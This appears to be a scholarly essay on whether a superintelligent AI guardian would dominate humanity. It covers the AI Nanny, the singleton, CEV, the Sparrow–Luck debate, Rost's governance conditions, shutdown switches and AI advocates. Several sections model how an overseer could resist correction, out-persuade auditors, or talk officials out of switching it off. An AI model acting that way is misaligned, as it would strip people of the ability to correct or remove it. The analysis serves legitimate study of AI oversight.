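If an AI overseer turned down the suspended nurse's appeal, there might be nobody who could overrule it. It could, however, hear her appeal within seconds, charge her nothing, explain its decision as often as she liked and treat her exactly as it would treat a large company. If it were also *aligned*, meaning that it reliably pursued the goals people intended it to have, it would bear her no ill will. In these respects, it sounds better than most of the officials and companies that hold safety powers now.

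### Proposals for a guardian AI

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wants an "AI Nanny" to protect humanity from its own inventions. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, argues that technology is making it easier for small groups to do enormous damage, and that nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly. He would build a more modest guardian first, about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its makers would program it to:

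- stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its ability to do its job;
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods;
- avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance;
- stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it was misinterpreting its goals;
- leave those goals unchanged, and hand over control of the world within 200 years.

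People would have little control over this nanny. It would decide for itself what they would oppose, without giving them a vote. If a "strong majority" means two-thirds, it could do something that 60% of people opposed. Goertzel says that a nanny leaves once the children have grown up, but his would hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than to people. In a later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considers a nanny that would hold back superhuman AI permanently.

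According to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon have objected that making such a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the nanny would provide little extra time.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses the more general term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. The machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security.

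A singleton need not dominate anyone, since its inhabitants might control it through elections. But Bostrom warns that a bad one would be very hard to escape. When a single country is badly governed, some of its people can emigrate, other countries can intervene, and more successful neighbours can inspire reform. None of this would help people living under a bad singleton, which might last for ever if its surveillance were good enough.

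Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute now called MIRI, wanted to avoid having anyone dictate an AI's goals. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Under this proposal, a superintelligence would work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up together for longer, and would act where those wishes agreed. It would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it.

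Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point. The AI would work out what kind of AI, law or constitution people would want, then replace itself with that, or shut down if they would want none of these. He hoped that direct voting would take over as people became wiser. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the plan only to someone extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

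The best-known recent proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He told a conference that people should stop trying to dominate AI and give it a "maternal instinct" (Rogelberg, 2025). He says a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, but he doesn't know how to build such an instinct, according to Entrepreneur. He was still promoting the idea in 2026, saying he preferred AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). In BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, he adds that only such AIs would protect people from rogue ones.

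A baby's crying affects what its mother does, but only because she cares about the baby. Pettit would not call that control, because the crying would stop working if she stopped caring. Hinton might reply that nobody could remove a superintelligence from power anyway, so its goodwill is the best that people can hope for. That may be true, but people would still have a master, even if his proposal helped them survive.

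### Sparrow's argument

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might decide to keep people as pets, if people were lucky. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that even well-treated pets should object. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, draws on Pettit to argue roughly as follows:

1. One party dominates another if it is able to interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis.
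2. Power over people is arbitrary unless they can contest its use, and can stop it if they aren't persuaded.
3. A superintelligent AI could interfere in anyone's choices and defeat any human attempt to stop it.
4. So the only thing that would restrain a friendly superintelligence is that it didn't want to do harm.
5. Benevolence is not an external control.
6. So a friendly superintelligence would dominate everyone, and people would live at its pleasure.
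7. People therefore have a strong reason, for the sake of their freedom, not to build one.

Sparrow's argument depends heavily on its third premise, which he takes from writers who worry about superintelligence. He says he can't judge how likely superintelligence is. His argument doesn't apply to an AI that people can reliably switch off, and he accepts that AI can often be a useful tool. He doesn't discuss Goertzel's nanny, but his argument applies to it because people would have no more chance of removing it than apes have of removing humans.

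Sparrow considers a friendly AI that asks people what they want, listens to their deliberations and carries out their decisions, acting as an executive while they make the laws. He replies that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason." This requires a government to justify itself in terms that citizens accept, which a consultative AI might do very well. It also requires that citizens be able to check a government that fails to convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would listen only for as long as it chose to.

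He also considers an AI that would never want to harm anyone. Such a machine could still do harm if it wanted to, he says, so people would remain subject to its will. To preserve their freedom, it would have to be unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would count as an agent. He also fears that if its goals were locked in, nobody could correct any mistaken idea it had of people's interests.

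Sparrow then applies the eyeball test. An AI probably won't have eyes, and looking into its cameras would do little to reassure anyone that it regarded them as an equal. He expects people to try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners. This is plausible if the AI's attitude to people could change, but flattery would be useless with an AI whose goals were fixed, so people might have no reason to try it. By Pettit's definition, people can be dominated even when flattery is useless, but as Simpson pointed out about the three masters, the need to flatter is much of the reason people care about domination.

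*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about benevolent superintelligent governors that face no effective challenge. It adds that Pettit's requirement of equally shared control would be hard to meet when the governing agent radically outperforms the people it governs.

Sparrow recommends reconsidering whether to do the research at all, but halting it would still require overseers. Somebody would have to stop everyone else from building a superintelligence, and MIRI's draft treaty shows how much power that could take. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that any way of preventing human extinction requires one or more bodies to hold the power to prevent it. People could at least hope to remove human overseers, but Sparrow's argument supports a halt only if the halt would dominate people less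 than the AI would.

### Luck's reply: should we want God not to exist?

The philosopher Morgan Luck compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People fly despite the risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was that hijackers would release them after a few traumatic days, they would refuse to board, whatever the odds. Life under a friendly superintelligence may be the best case, so it matters a great deal whether that life would be bad. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) argues that it might not be.

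He begins by replacing the AI in Sparrow's argument with God:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want to live under a dominator.
3. God would be a dominator, so in that case they should not want there to be a God.
4. Therefore people should not want there to be a God.

Luck's argument only requires us to imagine God as a being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI. It doesn't assume that God exists or has ever intervened in the world. Sparrow's points about the AI all seem to apply to God too. God's goodness doesn't give people control over him. He might consult them before sending a flood, but they couldn't overthrow him if he ignored their answer, and they can't look him in the eye as equals.

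A being with built-in limits on its desires can still be a real agent. A perfectly good God could not want to do wrong, and few theologians think this stops him from being an agent. Luck adds that most readers couldn't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

So anyone who would like God to exist must reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the first. He imagines two futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent despite the AI's efforts, and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. In one, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its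 AI dominates people.

Luck concludes that we should want to be *optimally* free rather than *maximally* free. People are optimally free when they have as much freedom as they can have under a dominator that interferes only when interfering is right. The dominator would have to count the loss of freedom as a reason not to interfere. For example, Luck thinks it should leave alone a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly but stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

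Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus for support. She argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing every possibility of parents misusing their power with impunity would sacrifice more important things, including children's interest in adequate care and intimacy. She still wants the least dominating way of raising children that gives them what they need. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

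Luck therefore accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that this is always bad. He isn't confident that a real AI would be the right kind of dominator.

### How much does Luck's reply show?

Some people will accept that they should not want God to exist. The anarchist Mikhail Bakunin wrote in the nineteenth century that if God really existed, it would be necessary to abolish him. But even people who would welcome God have good reason to treat an AI differently. God, as Luck describes him, is good by definition, whereas an AI is good only if its engineers succeeded, and other people have to take their word for it or find a way to check. Unlike God, an AI also has makers who chose its goals.

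The story of the two futures has a similar weakness, because readers know that the AI is right. People living under it would know only that it had overruled them. Its decision would look much the same to them if it had mistaken a peaceful mission for an attack.

The story also relies on an unusual choice, destroying alien civilisations, which is not a basic liberty because the aliens could hardly enjoy their own liberties at the same time. Republicans already want somebody to be able to stop such an attack. They object to a power that nobody can check, and the story would support such a power only if there were no other way to stop the attack. Luck could reply that there is no other way, because a corrupt humanity would use any control it had over the AI to switch off the AI's objections. This is a serious difficulty for republicans, but the natural remedy is to give the aliens some of the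 control rather than to leave the AI under nobody's control.

The comparison with parents gives Luck less support than he suggests. Parents' power is temporary, and other adults can restrain it. A teacher can report a child's burn, and a court can take the child away. Gheaus's standard is also demanding when applied to AI, because a guardian that nobody could remove would be acceptable only if no less dominating arrangement kept people adequately safe. Neither Luck nor Goertzel shows that all the less dominating arrangements would fail to do so.

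Luck also notes that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain a republic, and suggests that Pettit may be more open to AI government than Sparrow is. But Pettit was asking who could make republican institutions work, and those institutions contain many checks on power. An incorruptible machine that served under a court would be very different from one that nobody could overrule.

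Even so, Luck is right that domination is not the only thing that matters. If the alternative were a world where households had bombs and everyone lived at the mercy of their neighbours, a reasonable person might well choose the AI. Sparrow also allows that people might sometimes have to agree to become an AI's pets. Luck and Sparrow disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think the AI would dominate people, and neither rules out that this could be justified.

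### An overseer that could not do harm

Suppose engineers build an AI that is incapable of wanting to act against people's interests. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas. A goal that the AI cannot change seems to force it to track people's interests as they see them, so its power is not arbitrary under the 1997 wording of Pettit's definition. But under the 2012 wording it still dominates people, because they don't control it.

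Yudkowsky's proposal has trouble even with the earlier version, because it tracks what people *would* want if they were wiser, which may not be what they want now. Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know people's "real" wishes can bully them in the name of their own freedom. Yudkowsky shares this worry about human rulers, and says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks an AI needs different precautions because it would lack the human tendency to meddle in people's lives "for their own good." That makes abuse less likely, but Fred still can't make the AI take his protest as final.

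Whether the perfectly safe AI dominates people depends on whether it is able to harm them, given that it can never want to. On one traditional view, a person can do something if she would do it if she chose to. By this test the AI can harm people, because it would if it chose to. The philosopher Keith Lehrer gave a counterexample in 1968. A man has such a horror of red sweets, which remind him of drops of blood, that he cannot choose to take one. He would take one if he chose to, but it seems wrong to say that he can. By the same reasoning, an AI that cannot choose to harm people is unable to harm them.

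But republicans have reason to keep the traditional test. Imagine a slave whose master has a horror of violence like the man's horror of sweets. The master still has a whip and the legal right to use it on him. If we called the slave free from the threat of whipping, his freedom would depend on the master's psychology, which is what republicans want to avoid. Pettit therefore asks what would happen if the powerful party's will turned against someone, not how likely that is.

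It is harder to say whether we should also disregard the fact that the AI *cannot* turn on people. Bryan, discussing Gaus's general, excluded threats that would arise only if human psychology or the laws of nature were different. A threat that would arise only if an AI's psychology were different looks similar. Yudkowsky imagines that people might want a superintelligence to set a few background rules that they could learn and predict, as they now learn how nature behaves. If it enforced those rules and could do nothing else, people would be no more at its mercy than at gravity's. In that pure case, it seems wrong to me to say that the AI dominates them.

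 It would be odd to call a machine a master when it has no choice to make.

However, no engineer could be sure of having built an AI that cannot want to harm us. Unlike human psychology, which is a fairly fixed background to everyone's life, an AI's psychology is designed and tested by people who may have got it wrong, so we would have only their belief that it cannot want to harm us. Fixed goals also do not prevent honest mistakes. If the AI had a slightly wrong idea of people's interests, it would impose that idea on them for ever, and the same fixed goals that kept it from turning against them would stop them from correcting it.

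### Who keeps the AI aligned?

Alignment is an external control if people would notice and correct a change in the AI's goals whether or not the AI cooperated. If only the AI's own commitment to its goals would keep them in place, alignment is a form of self-restraint, and people are relying on the AI's character as a slave relies on a kind master's.

Goertzel's nanny would still be a dominator by this standard. It would have a strong inhibition against changing its goals, and he doubts that it would become greedy, because the saying that power corrupts is about human psychology. These reasons make a hostile nanny less likely, but they don't protect people if it turns hostile anyway. He concedes that it might misinterpret its instruction to be open-minded and then refuse to let anyone correct its other goals.

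The difference could be large over a long period. Suppose the nanny's goals have a 0.1% chance of changing dangerously each year. Over 200 years, the chance of at least one such change is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If people could detect and reverse 95% of these changes, the chance of at least one going uncorrected would fall to 1 − 0.99995²⁰⁰, or about 1%. Republicans would want people to have this ability to correct the nanny even if the yearly chance were far lower, because without it people would depend entirely on the nanny staying as it was.

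An AI that *allows* people to correct it is a harder case. Suppose its makers train it to accept being switched off, and it always does. If it accepts only because it wants to, and could resist if it changed its mind, then the off switch works only with its permission. Sparrow's point about consultation applies here too. The switch is an external control only if it would still work on an AI that no longer wanted it to. People could test that on a weak system, perhaps by training a copy to resist. They could hardly do so safely on a superintelligence, and they might be unable to follow its reasoning well enough to know what it wanted.

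An AI could still dominate the people who chose its goals if nobody could ever withdraw their orders. Ulysses' crew don't dominate him by following the orders he gave before he heard the Sirens, but they untie him once the ship has passed. Andrea, too, can have the key to her alcohol cupboard back at a day's notice. At 25 years to a generation, the nanny would rule over eight generations, and most of the people under it would never have given it any instructions.

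Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge," who would look at the future the AI was about to bring about and answer only yes or no. This would be an external control, since the AI would not start without a yes. But one person would make that single decision before anyone had lived with the result. Yudkowsky is unsure about the idea because people in 1800 might have vetoed much of the modern world, including interracial marriage.

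### Ruling through an AI

Companies keep today's AI models aligned from the outside, by testing, retraining and sometimes withdrawing them. This external control doesn't necessarily give any control to the people the models affect. If a company could rewrite a guardian AI's goals whenever it liked, everyone would be subject to the company's will, even if the AI's current goals were benevolent. The company would dominate them through the AI. Similarly, Steingrüber and Baum say that the coercer behind a shopping assistant's refusal is whoever set the assistant's limits.

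Such a company would be more powerful than an ordinary despot, who depends on other people's obedience. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire, and clerks sometimes leak documents. A ruler whose police were obedient robots would not have to worry about that, so aligning the robots more closely with the ruler would leave everyone else worse off.

Who dominates people therefore depends on who can change the AI's goals:

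| Who can change the goals | Whose power people live under |
|---|---|
| The company or government that built the AI | The builder's, exercised through the AI |
| Only the AI | The AI's |
| Nobody | The AI's, unless it truly cannot do harm; nobody can correct its mistakes |
| The public, through institutions it controls | Nobody's uncontrolled power, if everyone shares in that control |

A builder could avoid the kind of domination described in the first row by giving up its access once the AI was running. It would then stop dominating people, but it would already have made one enormous decision on their behalf. Goertzel says that installing his AI nanny would take either cooperation among the most powerful governments or some party acting "without asking everybody else's permission," and he finds both conceivable. In the second case, people would begin the 200 years under goals a stranger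 had chosen.

Yudkowsky insists that the programmers deserve no more say than anyone else, and he tries to honor that in his plan. He asks what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would tell them to consult all of humanity's considered wishes, not just their own, so he thinks he should do the same. This is a good test of fairness, but fair programmers can still have a great deal of power. He concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and that the programmers would have to define what counts as a wish and how to extrapolate it.

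His early rules for combining wishes show how much could depend on such details. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. That could protect minorities, but it could also favour fanatics, and the public would have had no vote on the formula. (Yudkowsky soon had doubts about building these rules into the starting design, partly because they might make it too hard to replace.)

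### Can a machine be anyone's master?

All this assumes that an AI is the kind of thing that can dominate people. One might object that a machine has no will of its own. Yudkowsky himself says his superintelligence would be better described as a "Really Powerful Optimization Process" and would not be a god.

A guardian AI would still count as an agent by Pettit's definition, which is about pursuing goals reliably and doesn't require consciousness or feelings. It also doesn't require that the agent could have had other goals. Sparrow's suggestion that an AI with fixed desires might not be an agent therefore fails under Pettit's theory, which he relies on.

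A simpler system could dominate people too. Pettit says lifeguards, who have only a few ready-made plans, would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. An AI that only approved or rejected DNA orders could dominate biologists if nobody could overrule it. But a program that only applied a fixed list of banned sequences, and had no goal it pursued in different ways, would probably be a tool, and the power would belong to whoever wrote the list.

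Pettit also requires that a dominator know about its power. Most guardian AIs would meet this condition, because they couldn't plan how to use their robots without representing what the robots could do. But an AI might have an ability it hadn't discovered, such as a way to get into a bank's computers. On Pettit's account, it would begin to dominate the bank's customers through that ability only when it discovered it. This distinction may matter little in practice, since the AI could make the discovery in a second without anyone else noticing.

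On Kolodny's theory, by contrast, nobody could be an AI's inferior, however much power it had, because he thinks only natural persons can be superiors. He accepts that being subject to an "alien power" may be objectionable, but thinks inferiority to another person is the more serious complaint.

Kolodny worries about the state because, without its robes and badges, it is "other people". If an AI replaced all the officials and no person controlled it, then by his standard this could remove one of the main threats of inferiority that citizens face. Some people may find that attractive, because they would rather take orders from an impartial machine than from another person. Others will take it as evidence that Kolodny has left something out, since people who could never change or remove their government would have lost something important even if no other human had gained power over them.

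Kolodny could still object to many guardian AIs. Whoever set an AI's goals would be a natural person or group of natural persons with enormous power over everyone else. And an AI that gave some people's complaints less weight for no good reason would rank them below their fellow citizens. On his view, people ruling through an AI is at least as bad as republicans think, but an AI that itself rules hardly raises a problem of hierarchy at all. Yet Sparrow's complaint that people would be pets seems to be partly about rank. If a superintelligence regarded people as people regard dogs, it would be strange to deny that they were its inferiors just because it was made of silicon.

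Sparrow sees a "profound tension between AI's freedom and our own." If people can rewrite an AI's goals or switch it off at will, they have the same kind of power over it that it would have over them if they couldn't. This wrongs the AI only if it can have interests of its own. Pettit and Kolodny both treat domination as a wrong done to natural persons, so neither theory as it stands gives an AI grounds for complaint. But if some AIs turned out to have lives that could go well or badly for them, it would be hard to explain why a kindly AI master over people is objectionable and a kindly human master over an AI is not. People might then have a reason to avoid building an overseer that they would have to dominate to stay free.

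## Can people control an overseer whose reasoning they cannot follow?

Being able to correct an AI overseer or switch it off gives people control only if they can tell when it has gone wrong. If a human official makes a bad decision, people can read her reasons and look for the mistake. An overseer much more intelligent than any person might give reasons that nobody could assess, so people might not know when to correct it or switch it off.

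People may be able to control an overseer even if they cannot follow its reasoning. Few voters could explain why their central bank raised interest rates, yet voters have some control over the bank. It is harder to say what makes that control work, and whether it would still work if the gap in ability between people and their overseer were far larger.

### The assumption of comparable minds

Tony Rost argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government share an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it can be justified in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept, so they have to be able to follow the justification. Pettit wants citizens to be able to contest arbitrary interference, so they have to be able to recognise it. Until now every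 government has consisted of people, so theorists had no reason to ask what happens when the assumption is false.

To find out, Rost imagines an AI with a fairly modest job:

- It is far more capable than any person or institution across a broad range of the matters that governments deal with.
- A constitution limits it to one field, such as watching for threats to human survival or checking that countries keep to a treaty.
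- National, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything else.
- Human institutions may constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
- They must also renew its mandate periodically.

Rost assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do this job. It is a much tamer overseer than the ones Sparrow and Luck argue about, and people have at least a legal right to remove it. He then assesses it against six conditions and counts a proposal as inadequate if it fails any one of them.

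| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the justification for the AI's authority | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | The AI discloses what it does, answers for it and can face sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | The people it governs can effectively contest what it does | Fails; needs new theory |
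| Limited scope | It acts only where other levels of government can't cope | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if the AI breaks down | Fails; better design might help |

Rost calls the four failures structural, because they would affect any AI that fitted his description, however well its engineers had built it.

The failure of scope is the easiest to picture, and it could happen in three ways. First, legislatures that see the AI doing its job well may keep giving it new ones. This is the most awkward route for supporters of democracy, because elected representatives would have approved every step. Second, the AI may act outside its mandate in a crisis, and the people it has just saved are unlikely to object. Third, its role may expand because the boundaries of a field such as "threats to human survival" are vague.

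Existing limits on scope are weak. National parliaments in the European Union can make the Commission reconsider a proposal that they think should be left to member states. Twelve of them did so in 2012 over a proposed regulation on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked political support. The rules would have allowed the Commission to go ahead despite the parliaments' objections.

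One might object that Rost guaranteed his result by applying tests from democratic theory to something he defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely pass the test of accountability. His reply shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The verdict on non-domination still depends on the premise that people can't contest a decision they can't understand, and that premise may be false.

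### Hidden reasoning and incomprehensible reasoning

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program called COMPAS when sentencing offenders. COMPAS estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Defendants couldn't find out how it had scored them because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. The court required that judges be warned about the program's limitations.

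COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and a statistician could have followed its method if they had been able to see it. Rost calls this problem *opacity*, which means that people lack access to the reasoning or the tools to interpret it. He uses *incomprehensibility* for reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access. A disclosure law or better research tools could fix opacity but would not help with incomprehensibility.

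Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible. He argues that its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't, so an AI that reasoned only in human terms would lose it. This argument seems too quick, because finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. A mathematician may spend years looking for a proof that a good student can check in an afternoon. Similarly, an overseer might use methods nobody understands to discover that a laboratory's air filters leak, and then tell an inspector where to hold the smoke detector to confirm the leak.

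So people could contest many of a superintelligence's decisions even if they could never have made its discoveries. They couldn't contest a decision if the evidence for it couldn't be reduced to anything they could check, as when the overseer forbids a line of research because it predicts that the results will cause a war in 15 years.

A reason that people can check might also not be the real one. The filters may leak, but perhaps the overseer closed the laboratory because the director had criticised the overseer. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), legitimacy depends on how the powerful reached their decision and whether they had the authority to make it, as well as on whether a good justification exists. But the article adds that the explanations people need don't depend only on seeing into an individual's mind. People can't see into a judge's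 mind either, but they can check whether she had jurisdiction and whether she treated similar cases alike. They could check the same things about the overseer, for instance by counting how many other laboratories with leaking filters it had left open.

### Checks that fail together

Central banks are hard for outsiders to understand, but Rost thinks three checks make them accountable. They publish minutes of their meetings, their heads testify before legislators, and politicians choose who runs them next. Legislators can still ask hard questions if the minutes are uninformative, and politicians can appoint someone else if the answers are evasive.

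All three checks depend on legislators and their staff economists being able to judge for themselves whether the bank is doing well. If the bank were run by a superintelligence whose performance they couldn't assess, they wouldn't understand the minutes or know whether the answers were good or whether to replace it. Rost's most useful point is that these checks would then stop being independent. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together because each requires people who can evaluate the overseer.

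Suppose, for illustration, that three checks each catch 80% of an AI's abuses. If they work independently, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of abuses get past all three. Now suppose that 30% of the abuses are too sophisticated for any of the checkers to recognise, and that the checks work as before on the rest. The share that gets through rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.008, or 30.6%. Adding a fourth check of the same kind only reduces it to 30.1%.

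A government that cannot follow its overseer's reasoning would do better with a check that doesn't require anyone to recognise an abuse, such as a mandate that expires on a fixed date, than with another committee, which would add almost nothing.

### Does control require understanding?

A beginner can't follow the calculations of a chess program that beats the world champion, but he still controls it, because he can see whether it won and can close it whenever he likes. Pettit defines domination in terms of whether people control a power. They can have this kind of control without understanding how the power-holder thinks, but they must be able to recognise a bad result without relying on the power-holder to tell them, and do something about it.

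Central banks meet this requirement fairly well. Many have a public target for inflation, and a separate statistics office usually measures prices. A voter who knows nothing about monetary theory can compare measured inflation with the target.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asked what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the *service conception*, also lets people follow an authority without working through its reasons. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well has reason to obey the board if doing so serves that aim better than judging each rule for herself, even if she doesn't know why the board banned slides.

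Raz adds that this holds only for matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. An AI might therefore have authority over purchases of dangerous DNA but not over whom people marry, even if the marriages it arranged were happy. People must also be able to know that an authority meets these conditions. Otherwise, Raz says, their belief in its authority is "haphazard."

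Placani doubts that people can know this. If an authority's directives have served the yacht owner well, she has reason to act *as if* it were legitimate, which is weaker than having reason to believe that it is. She may also have no way of weighing better results against the value of deciding for herself. Rost adds two problems that get worse as an AI becomes more capable. The AI might change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it might influence the measures people use to judge it.

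An AI *safety* overseer would be hard to judge even if it did neither. Suppose that without an overseer there would be a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe would then be 82% (0.99²⁰) under a useless overseer and 100% under a perfect one. Twenty such years would therefore favour the view that the overseer was perfect over the view that it was useless by a factor of only about 1.2. If it had banned 500 research projects in that time, nobody would know how many would have done harm.

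People could learn more by giving the overseer test cases whose answers they already know. They could also allow, under supervision, some of the less risky projects that it would ban. But a very capable overseer might recognise the test cases, and nobody would want to experiment with the projects it rated most dangerous.

Even an excellent record on the overseer's part wouldn't show that people were free, since a kindly master might have one too. Republican theorists ask whether people could stop an authority, which is a different question from Raz's about when they should obey it.

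### Dahl and the doctor

The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised *guardianship*, the view that those who know best should rule. In Rost's summary, Dahl thought that guardians would need an impossible amount of knowledge and virtue, and that no group had ever shown it had them. A superintelligence might have the knowledge. If so, opponents of guardianship need an argument that doesn't depend on the guardians' ignorance.

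In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl considered the common argument that people should defer to expert rulers as they defer to doctors. He replied that letting an expert make some decisions is different from giving up the final say, since a patient can still refuse an operation or find another doctor.

This is a good reply, but it overlooks how much patients depend on other experts to check their doctors. An unconscious patient can't refuse anything, and she probably wouldn't understand the operation if she were awake. She is safe partly because other people in the room know what the surgeon should be doing, and because a medical board can ask experts to review what happened. In nearly every familiar case where people control experts they don't understand, they rely on other experts who do. With a superintelligence there might be no such experts, which is the best reason to think that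 Rost is right about extreme cases.

Dahl's other argument is stronger. Many political decisions involve weighing one good against another, and technical knowledge can't settle how much each is worth. Suppose an overseer calculates that banning a type of research would delay a cancer drug by five years and reduce the yearly risk of a pandemic from 1% to 0.9%. Its greater intelligence might make those figures more reliable, but it doesn't give the overseer the right to decide whether to accept the delay. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that experts should be bosses. The Wisconsin court made a similar distinction when it allowed COMPAS to inform a sentence but not determine it.

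An overseer that only gave advice would be much less dominating, as long as people could really reject the advice. They might find that hard if the overseer argued much better than they did.

### An overseer that argues its own case

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. In text conversations about British policy, the models changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had spent hours practising against the AI that had beaten them.

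The AI's advantage seems to have come from making more claims. When it had to write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were also bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and found both about equally persuasive.

This is a problem for any plan to judge an overseer by its record, because the overseer could give its own account of that record and make three times as many claims as its critics. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that AI systems with bad goals could try to persuade their auditors. The experiments don't show that this would work, since they tested volunteers in an online survey and auditors would be more on their guard. Most of the effect also wore off within months, though an overseer might renew it by talking to people every day.

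A simple precaution follows from the result about length and speed. Courts already limit the length of legal briefs, and they could hold an AI overseer to the same limit and give its opponents time to reply. This might remove much of the advantage that present models have, but a superintelligence might need only a page to persuade people.

### A switch that the overseer cannot block

Rost describes three ways people could be able to shut down an AI. The AI might want to accept shutdown, engineers might build a barrier that it couldn't overcome, or it might not be clever enough to resist. The third contradicts the assumption that the AI is superintelligent. He also considers an AI that concludes that it should accept shutdown because people's trust helps it govern. Of these, only the barrier would be an external control, and nobody has shown how to build one for a superintelligence.

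Even if somebody can switch the overseer off, doing so would be a poor way to contest most decisions. If the overseer wrongly blocks a biologist's DNA order, no government will turn off its main protection against pandemics for her sake. She needs a court that can suspend that one decision while leaving the rest of the system running.

People also need to know when to use the switch. Ancient Rome had a partial solution. In an emergency the Senate could have a dictator appointed with sweeping powers, but for no more than six months. An expiry date works even if nobody can tell whether the ruler is abusing his power. If a chip stops working unless officials renew its licence, those officials have power over its owner. The public would have the same kind of power over an overseer that stopped working unless they renewed its mandate.

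People may come to need the overseer so much that they always renew it. If a month without it carried a 2% risk of disaster, people who wanted above all to avoid disaster would shut it down only if they thought it had more than a 2% chance of causing something equally bad that month. It could do a lot of lesser harm before they shut it down. To make the threat of shutdown believable, governments would have to practice working without the AI and keep human inspectors who could take over. This would look like a waste of money in every year that the AI did well.

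The number of people who must agree also matters. Suppose five officials can reach the switch, and the overseer has an independent 80% chance of talking each of them out of using it. If three must agree to suspend it, the overseer can prevent suspension by persuading any three, and its chance of doing so is about 94%. If any one official can suspend it for a few days, it must persuade all five, and its chance falls to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The second rule would cause more false alarms. Its benefit would also be smaller than in this example if an argument that persuaded one official tended to persuade the others.

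### An AI advocate

The biologist might do better with an AI of her own to argue her case. It could read the overseer's records, find similar cases and write an appeal overnight, for far less than the tens of thousands of dollars a modest lawsuit can cost. AI systems can already do some of this. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes one that can win a full competitive policy debate.

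An advocate could also help a judge deal with an argument too long for any person to follow. Suppose the overseer's case against the biologist has 1,000 steps, each simple enough to check. Her advocate says that it contains a mistake:

1. The judge asks the overseer what it has established by step 500.
2. If the advocate accepts that result, the mistake must come later. If not, it must come earlier.
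3. The judge does the same with the half that contains the mistake, and keeps halving.
4. After ten questions only one step is left, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the judge checks that step herself.

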